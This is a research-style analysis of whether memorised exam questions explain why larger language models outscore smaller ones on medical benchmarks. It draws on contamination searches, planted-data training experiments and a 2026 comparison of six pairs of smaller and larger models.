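Researchers who alter a benchmark can also report retention, the share of questions a model originally got right that it still gets right after the change. Low retention can be a sign of memorisation, but guessing also lowers it. In the following invented example, neither model has memorised anything.

If a small model knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it scores 55%, including 15 points from lucky guesses. When the options are reshuffled, it still gets the 40% it knows, but only a quarter of the 15% it had guessed correctly, or 3.75%. It therefore retains 43.75/55, or 79.5%, of its correct answers. A large model that knows 90% scores 92.5% and retains 90.625/92.5, or 98.0%. Losing a fifth of its correct answers makes the small model look like a memoriser.

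Using the size gap avoids this mistake. The small model also guesses right on some questions it had missed before, so its expected score is still 55%. The large model's expected score is still 92.5%, and *G* and *C* are both 37.5 points.

Real models come close to this pattern. Gupta and colleagues counted how often ten models answered the same MMLU question correctly with the answer options in both their original order and a shuffled one. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 80.3% on the original. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, it should be right both times on 75.4% of questions, and the observed figure was 75.3%. For the 8B version, which scored 66.4% on the original, the predicted and observed figures were both 58.0%. The larger model therefore retained 94% of its correct answers and the smaller 87%, a difference that guessing alone can explain. The other eight models fell 1 to 4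 points short of the prediction, which could reflect a preference for certain answer positions or memory of the original order.

The same reasoning fits Hanna and Feng's results. A model that guesses has only a 1 in 64 chance of choosing the same option in all four rotations, so nearly every guessed answer should change at least once.

| Model | MMLU accuracy (%) | Answers that change, predicted from guessing (%) | Observed (%) |
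|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 | 53.7 | 54.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3 | 33.7 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 23.8 | 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 20.4 | 22.5 |

The close fit doesn't mean that the models choose at random when they are unsure. They have also learned some wrong answers well enough to repeat them, which would make their answers more stable than guesses, and they may favour certain answer positions, which would have the opposite effect. But a weaker model's answers are likely to be unstable even without memorisation.

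### Scores near the ceiling

The size gap can mislead when one model is close to full marks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that altering a benchmark takes the larger model from 95% to 90% and the smaller from 70% to 60%. The gap grows from 25 to 30 points, which suggests that memory had not helped the larger model more. But the larger model's error rate doubles, from 5% to 10%, while the smaller model's rises by only a third, from 30% to 40%.

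Odds describe this better. A model's odds of a correct answer are its share of right answers divided by its share of wrong answers, and the odds ratio is the larger model's odds divided by the smaller model's.

| | Larger model | Smaller model | Size gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 95% (odds 19) | 70% (odds 2.33) | 25 points | 8.1 |
| Altered questions | 90% (odds 9) | 60% (odds 1.5) | 30 points | 6.0 |

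Measured by the odds ratio, the larger model's lead shrank. The result differs from the one in percentage points because the two measures rest on different assumptions. Comparing percentage points assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same amount, which can't hold near the ceiling, where a model has few doubtful answers to lose. Comparing odds assumes that harder questions divide both models' odds of answering correctly by the same number. If that is right, and harder questions fully explain the smaller model's fall to 60%, the larger model should have fallen only to 92.4%. Its further fall to 90% would need another explanation, and memorization is one possible explanation.

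Neither assumption is certain to hold for medical questions, so a finding about the size gap is more reliable when the point gap and the odds ratio move in the same direction. Both rose for the Llama 3 Instruct pair on GSM1k, the gap from 16.2 to 21.0 points and the odds ratio from 3.5 to 4.0.

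## Whether exam questions are in training data, and whether larger models gain more from them

Memorisation can widen the score gap between larger and smaller models only if exam questions were in the training data and the larger models gained more points from them. Researchers have searched training text for medical questions and tested models for signs of having seen them. The best evidence on whether larger models gain more comes from experiments that planted test questions in training data a known number of times, but no known experiment of this kind uses a medical exam.

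### Searches of training text

*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early search by Google for test questions in the training data of Med-PaLM 2, a medical model built on PaLM 2. The researchers counted a question as overlapping if a training document contained the whole question or at least 512 consecutive characters of it. They ignored the answer options because websites format and order them differently. By this definition, 0.9% of the MedQA questions overlapped, along with about a fifth of the MedMCQA questions and 48% of the medical genetics questions in MMLU.

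Question length probably explains part of the difference. A typical MedQA case is longer than 512 characters, so a match requires a long copied passage. A short MedMCQA question has to match in full, but that can happen by chance if its wording is generic. Lowering the threshold to 120 characters raised the MedQA figure to about 11%.

Med-PaLM 2 scored higher on questions that overlapped with its training data in six of nine datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on MedMCQA, at 4.6 points (95% interval 1.3 to 7.7). Even if memorization caused all of that difference, it raised the model's overall MedMCQA score by only about one point, because four-fifths of the questions did not overlap. The effect of seeing a question together with its answer could be larger, because the team could not tell which matching documents included the answer and so counted questions with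 and without answers as overlapping. The analysis covered only one model, so it can't show whether larger models gain more.

Several searches from 2026 cover the smaller text collections used to adapt models to medicine, and their results differ widely. *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning* compared 30,058 candidate training examples with 16,303 questions from ten public medical test sets. It removed the 4,015 examples (13.4%) whose question matched a test question exactly or shared a 13-word run with one. Most of these came from a collection of worked solutions to USMLE questions. A 13-word run can be a stock phrase, so 13.4% may overstate the overlap, but 188 of the matches were exact. Anyone who trained a model on the same collections without checking them would have trained it on test questions.

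By contrast, *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that only 0.12% of MedQA and 0.08% of MedMCQA overlapped with its fine-tuning data, based on shared runs of eight words. *MedLLM* (2026) describes a model with under a billion parameters, whose developers picked web text for its similarity to medical benchmarks. They found no exact copies of benchmark questions. Only 22 of roughly 1.2 million passages shared a 20-word run with a benchmark question, and a manual check showed that all 22 matches were common biomedical phrases. However, a model fine-tuned on uncontaminated data can still be contaminated if its base model had already been trained on the questions.

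MedAgent-R1 scored 73.0% on 100 new questions written by physicians, against an average of 75.1% on the public benchmarks. Its developers concluded that this ruled out inflation from memorisation, but with only 100 new questions, the true drop could be around 10 points.

Few developers publish their training data, so researchers sometimes search the web for test questions instead. Balepur and colleagues searched for each question together with its correct answer and had a language model judge whether the results contained the item. The best combination, Google with GPT-5, was correct for 86% of the items it flagged, but its published scores imply that it found only about 56% of the items that human searchers located online. Models tended to score higher on the flagged items, but none of the 12 benchmarks in the audit was a dedicated medical exam. Researchers did find medical test questions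 when they searched an actual pretraining collection as part of a later experiment on drug names.

### Testing models for signs of memory

Another approach is to test whether a model can recite the questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) did this with official USMLE practice materials bought from the exam's publisher. GPT-4 scored 86.7% on both the self-assessments and the sample exam, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 53.6% and 58.8%. OpenAI had not published the size of either model, though GPT-4 was reportedly much larger. Memorised questions could have contributed to GPT-4's lead of about 30 points.

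The team gave GPT-4 the first half of each question and had it write the second half. They measured how closely its text matched the original by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. GPT-4 reproduced no USMLE questions with a match of 95% or higher. On SQuAD 2.0, a public reading test, it reproduced 17% of the questions with a 99% match, so the method can detect strong memorisation.

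The negative result is weak evidence that GPT-4 had not seen the exam questions. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, acknowledges that such tests cannot guarantee this. A model may remember enough of a question to choose the right option without being able to recite it. In *Hubble*, the family of models with planted test items, four copies of a Wikipedia passage in the training data made it measurably more predictable to an 8-billion-parameter model, but the model did not recite such passages measurably more often until there were 16 copies.

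Correct answers to questions with missing information are also ambiguous evidence of memorisation. GPT-4 had no access to images in these tests, yet it correctly answered about 70% of the self-assessment questions that referred to one. It may have memorised some answers, or the text alone may have been enough. In the team's example, a man has had heartburn after late or spicy meals for ten years, and this history is enough to identify the cause without the photograph of his oesophagus.

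*MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* repeated the half-question test on newer models. The text from OpenAI's models had a median similarity to the original of only 20% to 25%, which the paper contrasts with several open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. But the median is a poor measure of contamination that affects a minority of questions, because it would hardly change if a model could recite one question in ten perfectly. Nananukul and Kejriwal have since used a different test, reconstruction, in which a model sees only the answer options and must write the question they belong to.

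Some tests check for unusually repetitive answers instead. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected 500 difficult questions from ten public datasets, including MedQA and MedMCQA. They had each model answer every question 50 times with some randomness and once without, always choosing the most likely next token. They counted a question as contaminated if at least one of the 50 answers was nearly identical to the one generated without randomness. By this measure, 25.2% of the questions were contaminated for MedGemma 27B, 11.8% for Llama 3.3 70B and 0% for HuatuoGPT-o1 70B.

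These rates are a doubtful measure of whether questions were in the training data. HuatuoGPT-o1 70B is built on Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3 70B, and its additional training can't have removed questions from what the original model had read. The difference more likely reflects how much each model varies its wording. Zhou and colleagues also found that accuracy fell notably for MedGemma and Llama 3.3 on 200 supposedly clean questions. But a model that repeats the same answer almost word for word is probably confident and therefore more often right, so removing the questions it answers this way would lower its accuracy even without memorisation.

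### Size and memory in models with searchable training data

Larger models memorize more of their training text word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) tested the GPT-Neo family, whose training data is public. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from that data and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages a model could complete by 19 percentage points.

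A larger model might also be better at guessing predictable text it has never seen. To check this, the team gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on different data. The largest GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed about 40%, so most of GPT-Neo's successful completions came from memory. These percentages don't apply to an average web page, because the team deliberately included many passages that were repeated in GPT-Neo's training data. Reciting text is also a different task from choosing an exam answer.

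Singh and colleagues examined benchmark scores directly in four Llama 1 models (7 to 65 billion parameters) and three Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion). They searched the training text for the longest run of words it shared with each test question. They then estimated the benefit from contamination by subtracting a model's accuracy on questions without a substantial match from its accuracy on the whole benchmark. On MMLU, the benchmark in the study closest to a medical exam, larger Llama models gained more than smaller ones, and the 65B model gained at least 10 points. The Pythia models did not show this pattern on MMLU.

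This evidence is correlational, because nobody removed the matching text and retrained the models. Questions on widely discussed topics may be both easier and more likely to have a match. The team also chose the cut-off for a "substantial" match separately for each model and benchmark, to make the difference between clean and contaminated questions as statistically clear as possible. This can exaggerate the estimated gain.

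An example from Singh and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the effect of contamination from that of ability. A mathematics question asks how many wheels are left over after someone assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The two larger Llama models answered it correctly and the two smaller ones did not. The closest training text has 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. Singh and colleagues think the match probably helped the larger models, but those models may have been better at arithmetic.

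### Planting questions in training data

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting questions in the training data and choosing at random which ones a model will see. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. They inserted questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, at random points in the training text, and kept 10,000 questions out as a control. They found near-duplicate questions in all the commonly used benchmarks and removed them, so that seeing one question would not give away the answer to another.

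In the main comparison, training text increased in proportion to model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this the Chinchilla ratio, after the model whose developers recommended it. The size gaps and odds ratios below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Copies of each question | 124M accuracy (%) | 1.6B accuracy (%) | Size gap (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
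| 0 | 42.2 | 52.1 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 48.1 | 67.6 | 19.5 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 56.9 | 82.3 | 25.4 | 3.5 |
| 32 | 80.7 | 91.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 |
| 144 | 96.5 | 95.4 | −1.1 | 0.8 |

Putting four copies of the questions in the training data raised the smaller model's score by 5.9 points and the larger model's by 15.6, which doubled the gap between them. With 144 copies, both models had learned nearly all the answers and the gap disappeared. Contamination can therefore widen or narrow the gap between smaller and larger models, depending on how often the questions appear in training.

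The gain from planted questions did not keep increasing with model size. The 774-million-parameter and 1.6-billion-parameter models both gained 15.6 points from four copies, so the gap between them was 2.9 points on both the unseen questions and the questions with four copies. When training text grows along with the model, each planted question makes up a smaller share of it, which may offset the larger model's greater ability to memorize.

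Gains rose more consistently with size when every model was trained on the same 7 billion tokens. Four copies then added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. This is closer to how developers train many model families. The PaLM models in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, for example, were all trained on the same 780 billion tokens, which is about 98 tokens per parameter for PaLM 8B and 1.4 for PaLM 540B. If the pattern holds at that scale, any exam questions in the text would have helped the 540B model more than the 8B model, unless there were so many copies that both learned them. But PaLM 540B is more than 300 times as large as the biggest model in the experiment.

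### Hubble at 1 and 8 billion parameters

*Hubble* extends the experiments with planted text to larger models. The team trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For each combination, they trained one version with planted text and one without. They removed 7,540 training documents that already matched planted material, then randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The planted test sets include MMLU and tests of trivia and common sense.

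The 8B model remembered more than the 1B model on all tasks at the same number of copies, and its memory became measurable with fewer copies. For models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three of the test sets. The paper shows accuracy by number of copies only in graphs, but it gives exact figures for how well an outside test can tell planted questions from unplanted ones. The test uses the probabilities a model assigns to the least expected tokens in a question. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. These are the scores for MMLU questions after training on 500 billion tokens:

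| Copies of each question | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The difference between the models is largest at 16 copies and disappears at 256, much as Bordt and colleagues' size gaps rise and then fall. The scores measure traces of memory rather than exam points, but they support the idea that size matters most at intermediate numbers of copies. With one copy, the test did only slightly better than chance even with access to the model's internal probabilities, which shows how hard contamination is to detect.

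Memorizing a question often helped the models little once the question changed. The team added some WinoGrande pronoun questions to the training data in multiple-choice form, then tested the models on fill-in-the-blank versions. In some of these tests, more copies made the 8B and 1B models' answers worse. The team also trained models on paraphrases of MMLU questions, and both sizes then scored at chance on the originals. If memory of medical exams is equally tied to the original form of the questions, rewording them should remove most of its benefit.

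The MMLU result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team ran the paraphrase experiment only on models trained on 100 billion tokens. The standard 8B model with that much training scored 28% on MMLU, barely above guessing, compared with 54% after 500 billion tokens. A model this weak may not benefit from paraphrases that would help a better one. Singh and colleagues cite other work in which fine-tuning on rephrased test questions raised scores significantly.

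Models also learned from paraphrases of another kind of planted text, biographies of invented people. After training on differently worded versions of each biography, the 8B model could pick out a missing personal detail with 89% accuracy, compared with 100% after exact copies. When given only a person's name, it did better after training on paraphrases than on exact copies. Medical facts appear in many wordings across textbooks and websites, so a model may learn them in this more flexible way even if it memorizes exam questions rigidly.

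### Forgetting during later training

Test questions that appear early in training may have no lasting effect. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions near the start of a 124-million-parameter model's training and then continued with new text. After five times the Chinchilla amount of new text, the model no longer had an advantage even on questions that had been inserted 144 times. Part of the reason is weight decay, a standard training setting that weakens the effect of earlier text by shrinking all parameters slightly at every step. From Llama 3 405B's published training settings, the team estimated that the model had probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data.

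Larger models appear to forget training questions more slowly. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of each question from four benchmarks into the training data of partly trained OLMo models with about 1 and 7 billion parameters. This raised the 7B model's accuracy by 17 points on average, and 87% of the gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. But the 7B model needed about six times as much new text as the 1B model to forget to the same extent, roughly in proportion to its size. So if a developer trains both sizes on the same text, the larger one should retain more of any exam questions that appeared early in training.

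Models may forget public exam questions less easily than questions planted in a single early batch. Copies on many websites would be spread throughout training, and Bordt and colleagues found that evenly spread repetitions had the strongest effect. *Hubble* found that models remembered more when all the planted text came in the last quarter of training, and kept no lasting memory of it when it all came in the first quarter. Medical fine-tuning happens at the end, so the USMLE solutions in fine-tuning data could matter more than a much larger number of copies in early web text.

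### How much this could add to a medical size gap

The experiments that planted test questions in training data included some medical ones, because MMLU covers medicine. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) counts 1,089 questions in MMLU's six medical and biological subjects, about 8% of its test set. MMLU supplied 22% of the questions in Bordt and colleagues' mixture, so fewer than 2% of the mixture would be medical. Neither Bordt and colleagues nor the *Hubble* team report separate results for the medical questions.

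A rough calculation can still show how much contamination could widen the gap between small and large models. In Bordt and colleagues' main comparison, planting questions in the training data widened the gap between the smallest and largest models by at most 15.6 points, with 12 copies of each question. If the gap widened by that much on every exam question that Google found in Med-PaLM 2's training data, the overall gap would grow by about 0.1 points on MedQA (1.7 with the looser 120-character definition) and about 3 points on MedMCQA. Memory could explain a whole 12-point lead only if about three-quarters of the questions were contaminated to that degree.

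Real gaps could fall well outside this range. In 2023, Google searched only one company's data, and only for exact wording. Newer training sets may contain many more exam questions. The experiment with a fixed amount of text suggests that a larger difference in model size could also produce a larger difference in how much the models memorize. MedQA's long patient cases contain more distinctive wording than most MMLU questions, but no one has tested whether this makes the answers easier to recall.

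## Six pairs of smaller and larger models compared in 2026

The largest model in the planted-question experiments had 8 billion parameters. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested much larger models that companies now offer, and their study comes closest to measuring the score gap between smaller and larger models with and without memorized exam questions. They gave the same questions to a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers and looked for signs that the models had memorized them.

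The 3,076 questions come from four benchmarks. They include the 1,273 test questions from MedQA and 1,000 validation questions from MedMCQA. Another 500 come from PubMedQA, where a model reads the abstract of a medical study and answers a research question with yes, no or maybe. The last 303 come from MedBullets, a set of patient cases written for people preparing for the later USMLE exams.

Each model was tested on these questions in up to three settings. In the first, it received the question with its options and chose one. In the second, it received only the question and had to write an answer. In the third, called reconstruction, it received only the options and had to write the original question. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model that was not among those tested, judged whether each written answer matched the key and whether each reconstructed question tested the same thing as the original.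 PubMedQA was used only in the first setting because its options are the same for every question, which left 2,576 questions for the other two.

### The size gap with the options shown

The larger models scored an average of 8.7 points higher across all the questions, 8.8 higher on MedQA and 10.8 higher on MedMCQA. The table gives each model's total parameters, followed by active parameters for mixture-of-experts models.

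| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model | Gap, all questions | Gap, MedQA | Gap, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss 20B (21B/3.6B), Aug 2025 | GPT-5.6 Luna (undisclosed), Jul 2026 | 10.9 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash (284B/13B), Apr 2026 | V4 Pro (1.6T/49B), Apr 2026 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 9B (9B), Mar 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus (undisclosed), Jun 2026 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 9.7 |
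| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B (8B), Jul 2024 | Llama 4 Maverick (400B/17B), Apr 2025 | 18.7 | 22.4 | 21.0 |
| Mistral | Ministral 8B (8B), Dec 2025 | Mistral Large 3 (675B/41B), Dec 2025 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Google | MedGemma 4B (4B), May 2025 | MedGemma 27B (27B), May 2025 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Average | | | 8.7 | 8.8 | 10.8 |

The average gap between the smaller and larger models was widest on MedBullets, at 13.4 points. It was only 1.3 points on PubMedQA, where the abstract supplies most of the information a model needs.

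The gaps vary mainly because the smaller models' scores differ so much. On MedQA, the smaller models scored between 67.5% and 94.0%, while the larger ones scored between 88.8% and 94.7%. For a hospital that can only run a small model, which one it chooses matters more than not having a large one. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9%, 24 points above Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly the same size but 20 months older.

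OpenAI and Alibaba haven't published the sizes of GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, so Nananukul and Kejriwal repeated the comparison using open models of known size instead. gpt-oss 120B beat gpt-oss 20B by 6.1 points, and Qwen 3.5 35B beat Qwen 3.5 9B by 1.4. With these two pairs, the average gap across the six developers was 7.2 points.

### How often the models could reconstruct a question

A model that can reconstruct a question from only its four answer options may have seen that question in training. Success rates ranged from 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus. The larger models succeeded an average of 7.2 percentage points more often than the smaller ones. Across the twelve models, those that reconstructed more questions also tended to have higher exam scores, with a correlation of 0.87.

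We would expect this pattern if larger models score higher because they remember more questions. It would also appear if better models are better at guessing a question's topic from its answer options. For example, a list that includes CRISPR probably belongs to a question about gene editing, and one MedMCQA question does ask for a gene-editing tool, with CRISPR as the answer. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) describes an experiment on this kind of inference, in which a model writes a question from the options and then answers it. For comparison, the model also answers an unrelated question with the same options. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite that work as evidence that models can sometimes infer the original question, and they treat reconstruction only as a proxy for memory.

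All twelve models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, averaging 88.4% on those and 81.0% on the rest. But questions that a model answered correctly and couldn't reconstruct made up 56% to 71% of the total, depending on the model.

### The size gap on questions the models could not reconstruct

Nananukul and Kejriwal did not report the accuracy gap between larger and smaller models separately for questions that models could and couldn't reconstruct. The gaps below come from their published accuracies on MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, and each is the larger model's accuracy minus the smaller model's.

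| Developer | Gap on all 2,576 questions | Gap on questions not reconstructed | Gap on reconstructed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12.4 | 88.6 − 75.6 = 13.0 | 93.2 − 87.2 = 6.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.3 | 88.0 − 87.3 = 0.7 | 92.3 − 93.6 = −1.3 |
| Alibaba | 6.4 | 88.0 − 82.4 = 5.6 | 94.0 − 88.7 = 5.3 |
| Meta | 21.8 | 83.7 − 61.6 = 22.1 | 88.7 − 74.5 = 14.2 |
| Mistral | 12.3 | 83.6 − 71.6 = 12.0 | 89.8 − 79.6 = 10.2 |
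| Google | 7.3 | 84.6 − 77.3 = 7.3 | 92.8 − 86.8 = 6.0 |
| Average | 10.1 | 10.1 | 6.7 |

The controlled size gap was therefore 10.1 points, the same as on all the questions. Replacing Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus with the open models of known size lowers both figures to 8.4 points. If reconstruction identified the questions a model remembers, and larger models led because they remembered more, removing those questions should have narrowed the gap. The gap should also have been widest on the reconstructed questions, but it was narrowest there for every pair.

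Both groups of models scored higher on reconstructed questions, and the larger ones had little room left to improve, so the narrower gap on these questions doesn't mean that memory helped the smaller models more. Measured by odds, the larger models' lead was nearly the same on both kinds of question, with an average odds ratio (a geometric mean over the six pairs) of 1.9 on the questions the models couldn't reconstruct and 1.8 on those they could.

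The controlled gap is also less informative than it looks, because the control removed so few questions. Each model reconstructed only 9% to 27% of the test, so its accuracy on the rest could hardly differ much from its overall accuracy. Removing the reconstructed questions lowered average accuracy by about 1.2 points for both the larger and the smaller models.

A second weakness is that the remaining questions differed between the two models in a pair. GPT-5.6 Luna failed to reconstruct 1,905 questions, and gpt-oss 20B 2,172. Questions that models can reconstruct tend to be easier, so Luna lost more easy questions than gpt-oss did. This probably makes the larger models look slightly worse than they would on a shared set. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that neither model in a pair could reconstruct, but the published averages don't allow this.

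The calculation also assumes that, without memory, models would do about as well on the reconstructed questions as on the others. If that assumption is wrong, memory could explain much more of the gap. On average, the larger models both reconstructed and correctly answered 19.9% of the questions, compared with 12.5% for the smaller models. If all of those answers came from memory and would otherwise have been wrong, memory would account for 7.4 points of the 10.1-point gap. This is an extreme case, because the models correctly answered 62% to 89% of the questions they couldn't reconstruct.

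A different comparison by Nananukul and Kejriwal also suggests that memorization doesn't explain the larger models' advantage. For each pair, they took the questions that only the larger model answered correctly and checked how often it could reconstruct them. In all six pairs, the larger model reconstructed these questions less often than questions in general, by an average of 6.5 points. If the larger models had scored higher because they had memorized questions, they should have reconstructed these more often than usual.

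But difficulty could explain much of this result. The smaller model got all of these questions wrong, so they are harder than average, and models reconstruct hard questions less often. The larger models' average reconstruction rate was 21.6% overall, which implies about 15% on these questions, compared with about 14% on questions they answered wrongly. The larger models therefore reconstructed the questions that gave them their lead about as often as other hard questions. This gives no clear sign of extra familiarity, but it doesn't rule it out.

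### Testing reconstruction as a measure of memory

These comparisons depend on whether reconstruction detects memorization. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran several checks, and most suggest that it mainly detects good guesses.

The researchers first tested the judge, Sonnet 5. It accepted 119 of 120 full paraphrases of benchmark questions and rejected all 156 reconstructed questions that the researchers had paired with unrelated items. It was less reliable on harder cases, such as short restatements and questions on similar topics, where it missed 16% of the true matches and accepted 4% of the false ones. These errors are too small to account for reconstruction rates of 20% or more.

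The next check was for details that a model could have supplied only from memory. Two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 read 120 accepted reconstructions, ten from each model, along with the options and the original questions. Both runs judged that a model could have inferred 107 of the 120 from the options and ordinary textbook associations, and that another ten did not test the same thing as the original. Neither found a reconstruction that reproduced a distinctive detail. Because the same model did all the rating, the two sets of ratings are not independent. The reconstruction prompt had also asked for the shortest possible question without invented patient details, which would have discouraged a model from writing down details it remembered.

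Guided completion avoids that problem by asking for the original text. The researchers gave each model the first half of each of 180 questions and asked it to write the rest. One prompt named the benchmark and asked for its exact wording, and the other described the text only as a medical exam question. A model that had memorised the benchmark should do better with the first prompt. Average similarity to the original, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 22.4 when the prompt named the benchmark and 22.3 when it didn't. Six models did significantly better with the prompt that named the benchmark, and four did significantly worse.

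Near-verbatim completions were rare, at 10 out of 2,160 with the benchmark named and 4 out of 2,160 without. Models that reconstructed more questions did not gain more from seeing the benchmark's name. These results are good evidence that the models can't readily recite the exams, but they don't rule out memory of the answers, just as GPT-4's failure to recite USMLE questions didn't.

The most informative check compared different models on the same question. If memory helps, models that can reconstruct a question should answer it correctly more often than models that can't. The odds of a correct answer were only 1.07 times as high for models that could reconstruct the question, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = .43). The 7.4-point advantage therefore seems to arise because some questions are easier both to reconstruct and to answer.

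This weakens reconstruction as evidence of contamination, and it equally weakens the gap between larger and smaller models measured after controlling for contamination. If a model mostly reconstructs questions by guessing, failing to reconstruct a question doesn't show that the model has never seen it. A model could have memorised that the answer to a certain case is "chlamydia" and still be unable to reconstruct the case from the four answer options.

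The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the 107 questions that all twelve models missed. For 65 of them, it judged the recorded answer to be wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option. These 65 questions allow a further check for memorisation, which the researchers didn't make. A model relying on a memorised key would have given the recorded answer, and none of the twelve did, so the models were not repeating the key on these questions. But the 65 questions are only 2% of the total and were selected because every model missed them, so they can't show how often a model relied on memory elsewhere.

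### How well the pairs isolate size

Nananukul and Kejriwal write that pairing models from one developer keeps the training recipe and data "roughly constant", but this is much more accurate for some pairs than for others.

The OpenAI and Alibaba pairs are the hardest to interpret. Nananukul and Kejriwal treat GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus as the companies' flagship models, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls Sol the flagship and describes Luna as the fast and affordable model, with the lowest price of three sizes. Luna may well be larger than gpt-oss 20B, but it also came out 11 months later, so its lead could come from newer training. Alibaba's flagship is also a different model, Qwen3.7-Max, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

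Qwen 3.5 35B, the open replacement for Qwen 3.7 Plus, has fewer active parameters than the 9B model. It also ran with its reasoning mode off, while the 9B model had reasoning on for the multiple-choice questions. With reasoning off for both, the gap grew from 1.4 to 4.3 points, which would raise the average gap from 7.2 to about 7.7 points.

Meta's pair has the widest gap and includes the oldest model in the study, Llama 3.1 8B. That model came out nine months before Llama 4 Maverick, which belongs to a newer generation with a different design. Without this pair, the average gap on all questions drops from 8.7 to 6.7 points.

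Mistral released its two models in the same month but may have trained them differently. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that the developers started with a 24-billion-parameter model, removed parts of it and trained the remainder to imitate the original. They repeated this to make the 14B, 8B and 3B versions. This process used only 1 to 3 trillion tokens, but the 8B model could also have inherited some of the 24B model's knowledge of the exams, including any memorised questions.

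The scores for the Google pair are open to question. In *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Google reports much lower scores for the same two models, especially the small one.

| | MedGemma 4B (%) | MedGemma 27B (%) | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Google's results | 64.4 | 85.3 | 20.9 |
| MedQA, Nananukul and Kejriwal | 85.6 | 92.0 | 6.4 |
| MedMCQA, Google's results | 55.7 | 70.2 | 14.5 |
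| MedMCQA, Nananukul and Kejriwal | 73.0 | 79.7 | 6.7 |

Different prompts can change scores, but a 21-point increase is surprisingly large for a 4-billion-parameter model. Nananukul and Kejriwal used the MedGemma models through an outside company that offers access to Google's released weights, so how that company ran them may also have affected the scores. Using Google's figures for this pair would raise the average MedQA gap across the six pairs from 8.8 points to 11.2.

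Both MedGemma models were also trained on questions from the same datasets as these exams. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists 9,275 questions from MedQA's training split and 182,806 from MedMCQA's. Google kept the test questions separate, so this isn't contamination in the usual sense, but the training questions gave both models extensive exposure to the exams' style and content. The 4B model was also trained on medical images, unlike the text-only version of the 27B model.

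DeepSeek's pair is the best controlled of those with a large difference in size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4 Pro has 5.6 times as many total parameters as V4 Flash and 3.8 times as many active ones. The two models share an overall design and a method of further training, and were trained on nearly the same amount of text, 33 trillion tokens for Pro and 32 trillion for Flash. They tied on the medical questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal explain the tiny gap by calling V4 Flash a speed-optimised variant rather than a substantially smaller model, although it has far fewer parameters.

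The tie is striking because Pro did much better on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions without options. It led Flash by 17 to 24 points, depending on how much reasoning the models did. On TriviaQA, which is easier, the untuned version of Pro led by only 2.8 points. A model the size of Flash may already be able to store most of the facts that medical exams require, and extra parameters may help mainly with rarer ones. High scores alone can't explain the tie, because Pro led by only 1.1 points when the medical questions were asked without options and both models scored about 60%. Heavy contamination could have evened the scores, as 144 copies of each question did in Bordt and colleagues' experiment, but the checks on reconstruction don't support that explanation.

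In four pairs, both models have published sizes and were released in the same month: DeepSeek's, Mistral's, Google's, and the 20B and 120B versions of gpt-oss. Their average gap on all the questions is 5.8 points. On the three benchmarks with reconstruction, it is 6.6 points overall and 6.7 on the questions the models couldn't reconstruct. This is probably a better estimate of the effect of size than 8.7 points, though the doubts about Google's scores apply to it too.

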